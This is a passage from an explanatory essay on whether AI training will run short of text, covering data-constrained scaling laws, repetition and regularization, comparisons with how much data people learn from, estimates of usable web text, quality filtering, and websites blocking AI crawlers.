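2,085.43/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658 ≈ 0.011.

Taken at face value, the estimate implies that more text of the same kind could lower the loss by at most a few hundredths of a nat. But it extrapolates to 300 trillion tokens, 600 times the largest dataset behind the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, nearly three times the corrected data term, and they could read losses from the chart's colours only to within about 0.01. The estimate therefore shows little more than that the data term would be small.

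A model could still lack many skills at that point, because loss is an average over all tokens and rare ones hardly affect it. Suppose a skill, such as using the right term in an obscure branch of law, matters for one token in a million. Suppose also that a model without the skill gives the right token about 1/150 of the probability it should, which adds about 5 nats to the loss on each of those tokens. The missing skill then adds 0.000005 nats to the average loss, so a data term of 0.011 nats could include over 2,000 such gaps.

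In a theory of scaling proposed by Eric Michaud, this is the normal course of learning. A model acquires separate skills, roughly from the most to the least commonly used, and the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theory to relate skills to data. If a very large model's excess loss falls as 1/D^β, the number of skills it has learned grows as D^(1−β). With the corrected β, going from DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.013 nats and give the model about four times as many skills. The theory may simplify too much, since skills can overlap and help one another, but it shows how a model could learn a lot while its loss barely falls.

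Direct evidence is weaker. Xu and colleagues compared two models with losses of 3.347 and 3.317 nats. The model with the higher loss scored 45% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other scored 55%. Those scores fall on either side of the 50% that guessing would give, so the 10-point gap may not reflect a real gain in ability from the 0.03-nat improvement. Scores on most of the other tests barely moved.

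Researchers often forecast a particular skill by predicting a model's loss on worked solutions and then converting that loss into a test score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried this on Delphi with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The conversion fitted well, but the loss predictions were inaccurate when extrapolated far beyond the fitted models, which made the predicted scores inaccurate too.

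### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once, but a developer who runs short of text can train for several epochs, or full passes over the dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps by training over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

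To describe the declining value of repetition, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. R* is a constant that their experiments put at about 15. For small R, the formula gives almost U × (1 + R), so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. As R grows, the exponential term vanishes and D′ approaches 16U.

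| Epochs | Effective data | Value compared with the same number of fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 U | 66% |
| 64 | 15.8 U | 25% |
| Unlimited | 16 U | approaches zero |

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so applying the table to it would count the benefit twice. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding program code to a dataset helped as much as doubling the tokens, even on tests of ordinary language alone.

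In their formula, repeating data can become useless but never harmful. This is a known fault, because real models eventually overfit. They memorize details of their training text that don't carry over to other text, and their loss on new text rises. Large models overfit sooner because they have more room to memorize. This also affects the calculation about unlimited parameters, since a model trained with ordinary methods can be too large for its data.

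### Regularization and ensembles

Regularization methods discourage a model from memorizing its training data. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only patterns the data keeps reinforcing last. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, which suits models that see each text once.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary weight decay, the loss never fell below about 3.75 nats, and the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size. When they tuned weight decay for each model, raising it to as much as 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily as the models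 grew. They extrapolated that it would level off at 3.43 nats for an infinitely large model.

They improved on this with ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text from different random starting points. This may help because each model learns only some of the useful patterns, and different models learn different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single infinitely large model. Extrapolating both the number and the size of the models to infinity gave a loss of 3.17.

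Such gains can be measured as data efficiency, which is how many times as much data the standard method would need to reach the same loss. Kim and colleagues extrapolate limits of 2.29 times with strong weight decay alone and 5.17 times with ensembles as well. Of the models they trained, a single 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 2.09 times and five together reached 3.75 times. The results from trained models are better evidence, because the limits come from fitting one curve to the end points of other fitted curves.

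This takes a lot of computing. A model with 1.4 billion parameters has 7 parameters for each of the 200 million tokens, about 140 times the usual ratio. At the same ratio, a developer with DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would need five models with 231 trillion parameters each. Running the result can take much less computing. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate new text, then trained one model of the same size on this text mixed with the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

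Their largest figure comes from a different setting, in which they continued training Llama 3.2, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of the gain came from basic tuning. The run on 73 billion tokens used an earlier paper's settings, and a smaller batch size alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Saving data is also easier when a model has already learned language.

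### The scaling laws of 2026

Several teams have since tried to write overfitting into the formula. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep the Chinchilla terms, count repeated tokens in full, and add a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ.

The penalty is zero for a single epoch. It grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as unique data increases. The fitted value of δ is above 1, so each further epoch does more harm than the one before. The fit is based on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Raising weight decay tenfold cut the penalty by about 70%.

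They also trained the models that each law identified as best for a given computing budget. With 500 million unique tokens, the law of Muennighoff and colleagues gave a 950-million-parameter model trained for 7 epochs, and the new law gave a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3. The new law's model had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the older law's model. Under the older law, half the computing budget had given a perplexity of 18.7, so doubling the budget made the result worse.

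*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a law in which, for any fixed amount of unique data, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited computing. This contradicts the Chinchilla formula, in which more parameters always help a little. The law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, which covered small image, physics and language models as well as language-model runs published by others. It also seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose loss kept falling as their models grew. The results probably differ because Bryant and Liu describe a fixed training recipe, while Kim's team retuned weight decay at every model size. If so, making a model too large may worsen its loss only when the training settings aren't adjusted to its size.

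Xu and colleagues trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and tuned the settings for each combination. Larger models benefited more from extra data, as Videau and colleagues also found. A formula that accounts for this relationship predicted held-out losses with about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error. Xu and colleagues then also trained the models to predict the next token when random parts of the preceding text were hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

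Tuning every model separately takes too much computing at large sizes. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits formulas for the best settings. The best weight decay rises with model size and the number of epochs, and falls as unique data increases. The team combined these formulas with a scaling law that covers ensembles, using models with 30 million to 398 million parameters, 25 million to 400 million unique tokens and mostly 2 to 64 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the earlier recipe's loss got no lower than 3.35 nats, and its predicted loss rose again with more computing. The new recipe's loss fell below 3.20 nats and kept improving with more computing. The team checked its predictions at up to 12 times the computing used for the fits.

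| Work | Parameters | Unique tokens | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | up to 8.7 billion | 44 billion, repeated four times (largest model) | loss within 0.5% of fresh data |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million to 1.4 billion | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 3.75 times the data (5.17 extrapolated) |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion | perplexity 17.7 instead of 19.3 |
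| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million | about 1.3 times the data (partly extrapolated) |
| Baron and colleagues | 30 million to 398 million | 25 million to 400 million | loss lower by over 0.15 nats |

These gains can't be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. Strong weight decay is part of all the later recipes, and the factor of 1.3 from hiding text is for training that already uses it.

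All of the experiments are small next to current training runs. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 750 times the 44 billion in the largest test of four epochs, and about 20,000 times the 1.6 billion in the largest test of ensembles trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at each of their four dataset sizes, and the curves they fitted imply a constant factor at any size, but the sizes they tested span only a factor of eight. Developers can probably count on text repeated for a few epochs to be nearly as good as new text. It is not known whether strong regularization and ensembles would still reduce the data needed by a factor of four or five at 33 trillion tokens. Testing this at the same ratio of parameters to data would take models more than a hundred times larger than DeepSeek's.

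## Why people seem to learn from far less

People seem to learn from roughly a hundred thousand times less text than a current model, a far larger reduction than regularization and ensembles offer. The brain is therefore the best evidence of how little data general intelligence requires. The size of the gap depends on whether we count only words as a person's data, everything that reaches the senses, or also what evolution built into the brain.

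### Words heard and read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at about 15 waking hours a day come to roughly 100,000 hours, so the total by adulthood is

2,000 × 100,000 = 200 million words.

Patel calls these words tokens. At four tokens to three words, they would be about 270 million tokens, which makes little difference here. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses an older estimate of 30,000 words a day for children, which gives almost the same total. The figure varies a lot between people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review, gives a range of 30 million to 400 million words by age 20.

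Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold". A difference that large would require a training set of at least 200 trillion tokens, and no developer has published one that large. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 120,000 times the human estimate of 270 million. Using Xie and Alanwar's range for people instead gives a ratio between 60,000 and 800,000. A factor of 100,000 is a safer summary, although closed models may well have used more data than open ones.

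The same 33 trillion tokens are as much language as 120,000 people take in before adulthood. The model has to learn tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, which no single person does, and this breadth probably explains a good part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it. If a thousand specialists with completely separate upbringings pooled everything they had heard and read, they would have 270 billion tokens, and DeepSeek's training set would still be 120 times larger.

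### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data this involves. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. If each carries 10 bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, the total is

2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

LeCun compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes, and concluded that the child had seen more than fifty times as much data as the largest language models.

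Ten bytes per fibre is too high. Xie and Alanwar describe the work of Koch and colleagues, who recorded from seven types of retinal output cell in guinea pigs and estimated 875,000 bits a second for the whole retina. For the million or so output cells of a human retina, that scales up to about 10 million bits a second. Each fibre then carries 10 bits a second, where LeCun assumed 80. The second eye sees nearly the same scene as the first, so suppose that it adds only 20%. A 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has then received

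1.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or 300 terabytes. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, near the top of the published range, contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, assuming 4 characters per token and 1 bit per character. By this count the child's eyes have delivered 15 times as much information as the corpus.

Even a factor of 15 overstates how much more data vision provides than text. The figure for text excludes whatever a good model could predict, while the figure for vision excludes only what the retina discards. An hour in one room therefore counts as 43 billion bits, though most of them describe furniture that hasn't moved. If the text is also counted uncompressed, at 2 bytes a token, the factor drops to about 4.

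Patel's estimate is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of sensory tokens by adulthood. He gives no derivation, but he presumably counts the tokens an AI model would need to represent the same experience. At the 30 tokens per second of video that Villalobos and colleagues assume, 100,000 waking hours come to 11 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, they come to 360 billion. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay that proposes a new way to train models, supports such low rates. It argues that the raw bitrate of the senses is meaningless because the input is so repetitive, and that attempts to measure the content of images, video or sound usually yield the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. On Patel's count, DeepSeek's training set is about 90 to 3,000 times what a person takes in, rather than 120,000 times.

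The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that a person's senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, while behaviour expresses about 10. Their input figure is a hundred times the one based on Koch, probably because it counts signals before the retina compresses them. Speech conveys about 39 bits a second in each of 17 languages, and reading takes in 28 to 45. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits a second applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The limit is also a poor measure of how much the brain learns, since people can recognize faces they could never describe.

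| What is counted | Rate | Total over 100,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| All sensory input (Zheng and Meister) | 10⁹ bits a second | 45 petabytes |
| Optic nerves (LeCun) | 1.6 × 10⁸ bits a second | 7.2 petabytes |
| Optic nerves (based on Koch and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second | 540 terabytes |
| Vision as tokens in an AI model | 30 to 1,000 tokens a second | 11 to 360 billion tokens |
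| Words heard and read (Patel) | 2,000 words an hour | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits a second | 450 megabytes |

### Blind and deaf people

Patel argues that the volume of sensory data is not what makes people intelligent, because people who lack a sense are not much less intelligent than others. The argument is strongest for blindness, because vision supplies most of the bits. Xie and Alanwar reproduce estimates from the 1980s that put vision at 10⁷ bits a second, touch at 10⁶, hearing and smell at 10⁵ each, and taste at 10³. By those figures, a person born blind misses about 90% of normal sensory input.

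Lacking sight or hearing has surprisingly narrow effects. People born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals. They differ most about colour, but have the same understanding of why objects have the colours they do. Patel estimates that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, and they are just as intelligent. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, however, says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

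One answer is that blind people still receive a lot of data through their other senses. Estimates from the 1980s put those senses at 1.2 million bits a second, or 54 terabytes by adulthood, compared with 20 terabytes of information in the 40-trillion-token corpus, calculated as before. Blindness therefore shows that people can lose nine tenths of their sensory data without losing general intelligence, but not that they could do without the rest. This answer depends heavily on the figure for touch, which nobody has replaced with a modern measurement.

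The senses also overlap. A blind child can learn by touch that objects persist when nobody is holding them, and can learn from conversation what things look like. The brain adapts too, and in people born blind it uses part of the cortex that normally handles vision to process sentences. These answers explain how blind people do so well, but accepting them means accepting much of Patel's point. If most of the visual stream repeats what a child can learn in other ways, the petabytes of visual data can't explain why people need so little text.

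Language may be harder to replace than vision. When Nicaragua expanded a school for deaf children, the pupils turned the gestures they had used at home into a full sign language within two cohorts. Adults who had learned only its early form as children do worse on tests of whether they understand that someone else holds a false belief, despite having had normal sight all their lives. This is one group in unusual circumstances, but it suggests that people can learn things from about a gigabyte of language that they do not learn from far more visual data.

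### Models trained on a child's share of words

The most direct test is to give a model about as many words as a child hears. BabyLM, an annual competition now in its fourth year, limits entrants to 100 million words, or to 10 million in a smaller track. Ziv and colleagues equate the larger amount with about nine years of childhood and the smaller with about one year.

Its best-known test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model in the studies it reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million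 words and process syntax much as adults do.

The gap is small on common points of grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The extra text used to train a model of that size adds little to its score on this test.

The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. English speakers turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A learner could instead conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, which would give "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Children don't seem to consider that rule seriously. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 50 million words score barely above chance on forming such questions, and that increasing the training data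 from 10 million to 50 million words does not help.

Models trained on this little text also have weak knowledge of the world. The model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 59.5% on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. That was the highest score in the 100-million-word track, and guessing would give 50%. A child could learn much of this by watching and handling things, so the sensory explanation is more convincing here than for grammar. So far, adding images to the training data has not supplied the missing knowledge. No entry in 2024 beat the organizers' own models for text and images, and the only entry in 2025 scored below them. The organizers think this may be partly because their rules required entrants to use image data that a separate model had already processed.

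Models in the competition have advantages over children that the 100-million-word figure doesn't reflect. They can go through the same text up to ten times in training, while a child hears each sentence once. Entrants can also use help that children don't have. *Qwenfant* (2026) improved on its starting point by having a large language model summarize and translate the training text, so some of the benefit may come from the enormous dataset used to train that larger model.

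The simple way that adults talk to children doesn't seem to explain why people need so little data either. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia, with 4.3 million words of text in each case. Another study, however, found an advantage for child-oriented text.

### What evolution may have supplied

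Evolution may have done the equivalent of pretraining, so that a child doesn't start from nothing, but Patel argues that the genome is too small for that. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but each of its 3 billion base pairs takes only 2 bits, so 750 megabytes is closer. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. The genome could not store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells), even at one bit each. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

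The genome is too small to hold as many parameters as a large model, but it could still give a child a strong head start. A few megabytes of useful assumptions about objects, causes or sentence structure could make the right hypotheses more probable and greatly reduce the data a child needs. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born with such assumptions about grammar, and the models' failures on questions fit that view. But as Bazin and colleagues point out, these failures don't prove it, because a different learner without built-in grammar might succeed.

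An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much prior knowledge helps people learn. They made versions of a simple platform game that removed cues players rely on, by replacing recognizable objects with plain blocks, disguising the ladders and ledges, or turning the game on its side. When they masked the main cues about objects together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A reinforcement-learning agent playing a smaller version of the game did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never used them.

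The experiment does not show how much of that knowledge is innate. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, and the players were adults who had spent decades learning about the world. Even the hardest version did not remove everything they knew, since they could still assume that objects persist and that pressing a button has an effect.

Evolution may also have shaped what the brain finds rewarding. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argues that innate rewards such as curiosity and social approval explain much of human efficiency, because they direct attention to experiences worth learning from. AI research offers some support for this. Agent57, a game-playing system with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games it was tested on, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that agents without such a reward hardly make progress.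 This shows that a curiosity reward improves exploration, but not that it would let a system learn language from as few words as a child hears.

### Bigger brains and better choices

The brain is also much larger than any current model, if one synapse counts as one parameter. Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, a twentieth of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Larger models learn more from the same data, but the scaling laws for current designs imply that increasing a model's size can cut the data it needs by a factor of about ten at most.

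*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that a very different training method could escape this limit. It proposes taking models with far more parameters than their data seems to justify and training them in large, abrupt steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset. Such a model would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, then settle on solutions that generalize well. The essay suggests that brains may work this way, which would explain why people remember so little of what they read yet make fewer baffling mistakes than language models. It presents the idea as speculation, which developers could test by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps.

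Children can also choose what to learn, and in theory a learner that always asks the most informative question needs far less data than a passive one. According to the same essay, real children probably don't come close to this. They may watch one video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game almost at random. In BabyLM's 2025 track for interactive training, the winning model learned from a larger model's feedback, but Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. Arranging the text from easy to hard has not helped consistently either. Neither experiment lets a model choose what to learn, so it remains unclear whether choice helps explain why children need less data.

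### Three readings of the gap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the gap points to a much better algorithm that nobody has found. His best argument is that even after 18 years of videos, books and simulated worlds, no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, companies would already use it. He also objects to dismissing the gap because machines can replay old experience many times. People can replay memories too, but they mostly stop taking in anything new while they do. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could learn everything it needs on a single gaming graphics card, mainly because of how much computing he thinks the brain does. The data gap alone would not support that guess.

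Patel agrees that people learn fundamentally more efficiently, and his best evidence is how models learn new skills after pretraining. To teach a model one more professional skill, developers hire hundreds of experts or more to write examples and grading criteria. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. By this stage the model has already had its equivalent of evolution and childhood, so neither can explain the difference.

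The opposing view is that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. An adult who learns something new has decades of experience to build on, while the AI system often starts with random parameters. Developers have also had little reason to save data, because new text was usually a cheaper way to improve a model than extra passes over old text. Known methods, such as learning inside a world model, could close much of the remaining gap, and many of them use extra computing to get more out of each example. On this view, then, human efficiency can be explained without a missing algorithm, and the gap gives no reason to expect that human-level AI could be trained on a gaming graphics card.

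In-context learning is the best evidence for this view. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, or pick up a new notation from a single example. If pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, in-context learning should be compared with an adult learning something new, and models then look roughly as efficient as people. But what a model learns this way is lost when the context ends, unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. In-context learning also works less well for skills that take a person months of practice, which is presumably why developers still pay experts to help train models.

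The fair comparison depends on the question. To estimate the data needed to build a superintelligence from scratch, one has to count all the pretraining data. In-context learning is a better guide to how much more data a finished system would need for each new task. But models also need a lot of training data to develop the ability to learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not emerge reliably in models trained on 100 million words, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 30,000 words a day, a child would need more than two centuries to hear that much.

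## How much text exists and who may use it

Unless someone finds a way to train models on as few words as a child encounters, developers will keep needing tens of trillions of tokens of text. Most of it comes from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the web holds about 300 trillion usable tokens. That estimate relies on several uncertain numbers, and developers are not free to use all of the text.

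### Counting the public web

The team used Google's index as a stand-in for everything search engines can find. Google does not publish the size of its index, but it reports roughly how many pages contain a given word. If a common word appears on a tenth of the pages in a known sample, and Google reports 25 billion pages with that word, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team's central estimate is also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

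The amount of text per page comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved over 250 billion web pages since 2008. Without its formatting code, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of text. At 4 bytes a token, the total is

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

The published figure is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It is higher because the team simulated the whole range of each input, and the range for the number of pages extends much further up than down.

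Two adjustments turn this raw stock into an effective one. Going by earlier filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text without losing much performance. Training on the same text several times then makes it worth 2 to 5 times as much. Near the middle of both ranges, the result is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens,

with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Leaving out the allowance for repetition gives only about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be a third of that if they were all distinct web text, which they probably are not.

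As a check, the team also estimated how much text internet users upload, which came to between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding earlier years, when there were fewer users, brings the total for the whole web to about 3,100 trillion tokens. This is six times the estimate for the indexed web, which is plausible because the whole web includes social media and other places that search engines mostly can't reach.

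### When developers would use it all

Epoch AI's first forecast was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They counted about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers and half from selected web pages. The estimated stock later grew about fivefold because carefully filtered web text turned out to train better models than curated collections, and experiments with repeated text raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5.

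The date in the 2022 forecast was roughly right. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire stock. That estimate was wrong because it included only text that looked good to people. Today's estimate could be wrong in the same way, since it depends on what current filters can find in web pages.

For the 2024 forecast, the team averaged two projections of training set size, giving each equal weight. One continued the historical growth of about 2.4 times a year. The other estimated the data a compute-optimal model would need as computing budgets grew. Together they indicate that training will use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. Growth of the web hardly affects the date. Epoch AI's director told Semafor, in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, that data on the internet grows by about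 7% a year, while the amount used in training was growing by 200%.

Disclosed training sets have since grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Growth of 2.4 times a year from the team's starting point of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have led to 58 trillion in 2026. Of the models with published figures, Inkling comes closest at 45 trillion, but that includes images, audio and video. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens for its largest model. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion, of which 54.6% were computer code, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story*. That leaves under 14 trillion for everything else. Growth from Llama 3's 15 trillion to DeepSeek's 33 trillion was only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2032, at the late end of the interval.

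The leading closed models could be using much more data than this. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the form has only three size bands for text. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all report more than 10 trillion tokens, but so does an open model with just 3 billion parameters. IFP argues indirectly that the closed datasets are not enormous. Using 10 to 100 times as much data would take 10 to 100 times as much computing, and the number of chips that leading developers use for training fits the dataset sizes attributed to them. This is good evidence that the datasets are not 100 times larger than believed, but much weaker evidence that they are not 3 times larger. A factor of 3 would bring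 full use forward by two or three years at the slower growth rate.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still estimates the stock of text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still expects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. It adds that growth in the use of text could slow because developers are moving computing power to reinforcement learning, which needs much less human-written text. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects a serious shortage of text relative to the computing power available in 2028 to 2030, but is not confident because published research on data efficiency mostly assumed unlimited data.

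Progress would not stop after models had trained on all the text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more computing before levelling off. Hiring people to write more is a poor alternative. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

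### What filters throw away

Raw web data contains menus, advertisements, spam and many duplicate pages. To build a training set, developers first extract the main text and use simple rules to drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language. They then remove duplicates, score the remaining pages for quality with a small model called a classifier, and keep the pages that score above some threshold.

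To build FineWeb-Edu, a team at Hugging Face had a large language model rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and ran it over FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They kept the pages that scored 3 or higher, which contained only 1.3 trillion tokens. To compare the two collections, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each. The filtered text raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

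DataComp-LM is a competition in which every team starts from the same 240 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text, so that differences in results come from the filtering. A very simple classifier worked best for the organizers. It learned to tell clear answers and explanations from ordinary web pages by looking at words and pairs of words, and they kept the top-scoring 10% of the text left after the earlier steps. The final collection had 3.8 trillion tokens, 1.6% of the starting pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion of them scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points better than the best previous model with open training data, while using 40% less computing.

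These filters are much stricter than the 10% to 40% assumed in the stock estimate. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that building FineWeb removed about 85% of tokens. The educational filter then removed 91% of what remained. If only text of FineWeb-Edu's standard were worth using, the stock would be far below 300 trillion tokens.

Whether it is worth using anything else depends on the size of the training run. A small run can train on the best pages alone and never repeat one. A large run on the same pages has to go through them many times, and each pass adds less. The formula for repeated data from Muennighoff and colleagues allows a rough comparison for a run of 33 trillion tokens:

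| Collection | Distinct tokens | Passes | Equivalent in fresh tokens of the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (strict filter) | 1.3 trillion | 25 | 17 trillion |
| FineWeb (loose filter) | 15 trillion | 2.2 | 32 trillion |

The strict filter would be better for this run only if its text were worth almost twice as much per token. In a run of 1.3 trillion tokens, it would be better even if its text were worth only slightly more. A developer who chooses a filter for a large model by testing on small ones can therefore choose one that is too strict. This may be why *K2-Horizon* chose its mix of data by the benchmark scores predicted for full-sized training runs.

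The tests also influence what counts as quality. MMLU and ARC are exams, so models trained on textbook-like pages will do well on them. Raising FineWeb-Edu's threshold above 3 further improved scores on knowledge and reasoning, but scores on two tests of everyday situations and physical common sense fell considerably. A system meant to be good at everything probably needs some of the rejected pages, such as a thread in which mechanics argue about a strange engine noise.

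### Websites that turn crawlers away

Most websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. The file is only a request that crawlers can ignore. By 2024, these files fully barred AI crawlers from about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and from 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Nearly all of these restrictions were added within a year. Websites' terms of service, which often contradict their robots.txt files, restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

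Websites block OpenAI's crawlers far more often than those of other AI developers, perhaps because OpenAI is better known. Blocking has also become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers.

Restrictions on crawling have so far probably reduced the quality of the available text more than the quantity. A site that bars crawlers today withholds what it publishes from now on, but the copies already in Common Crawl and in developers' own archives remain. News sites and busy forums are more likely to bar crawlers than abandoned blogs are, so a developer who obeys every restriction will have plenty of old text but less and less that is recent and well edited.

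### Books and the courts

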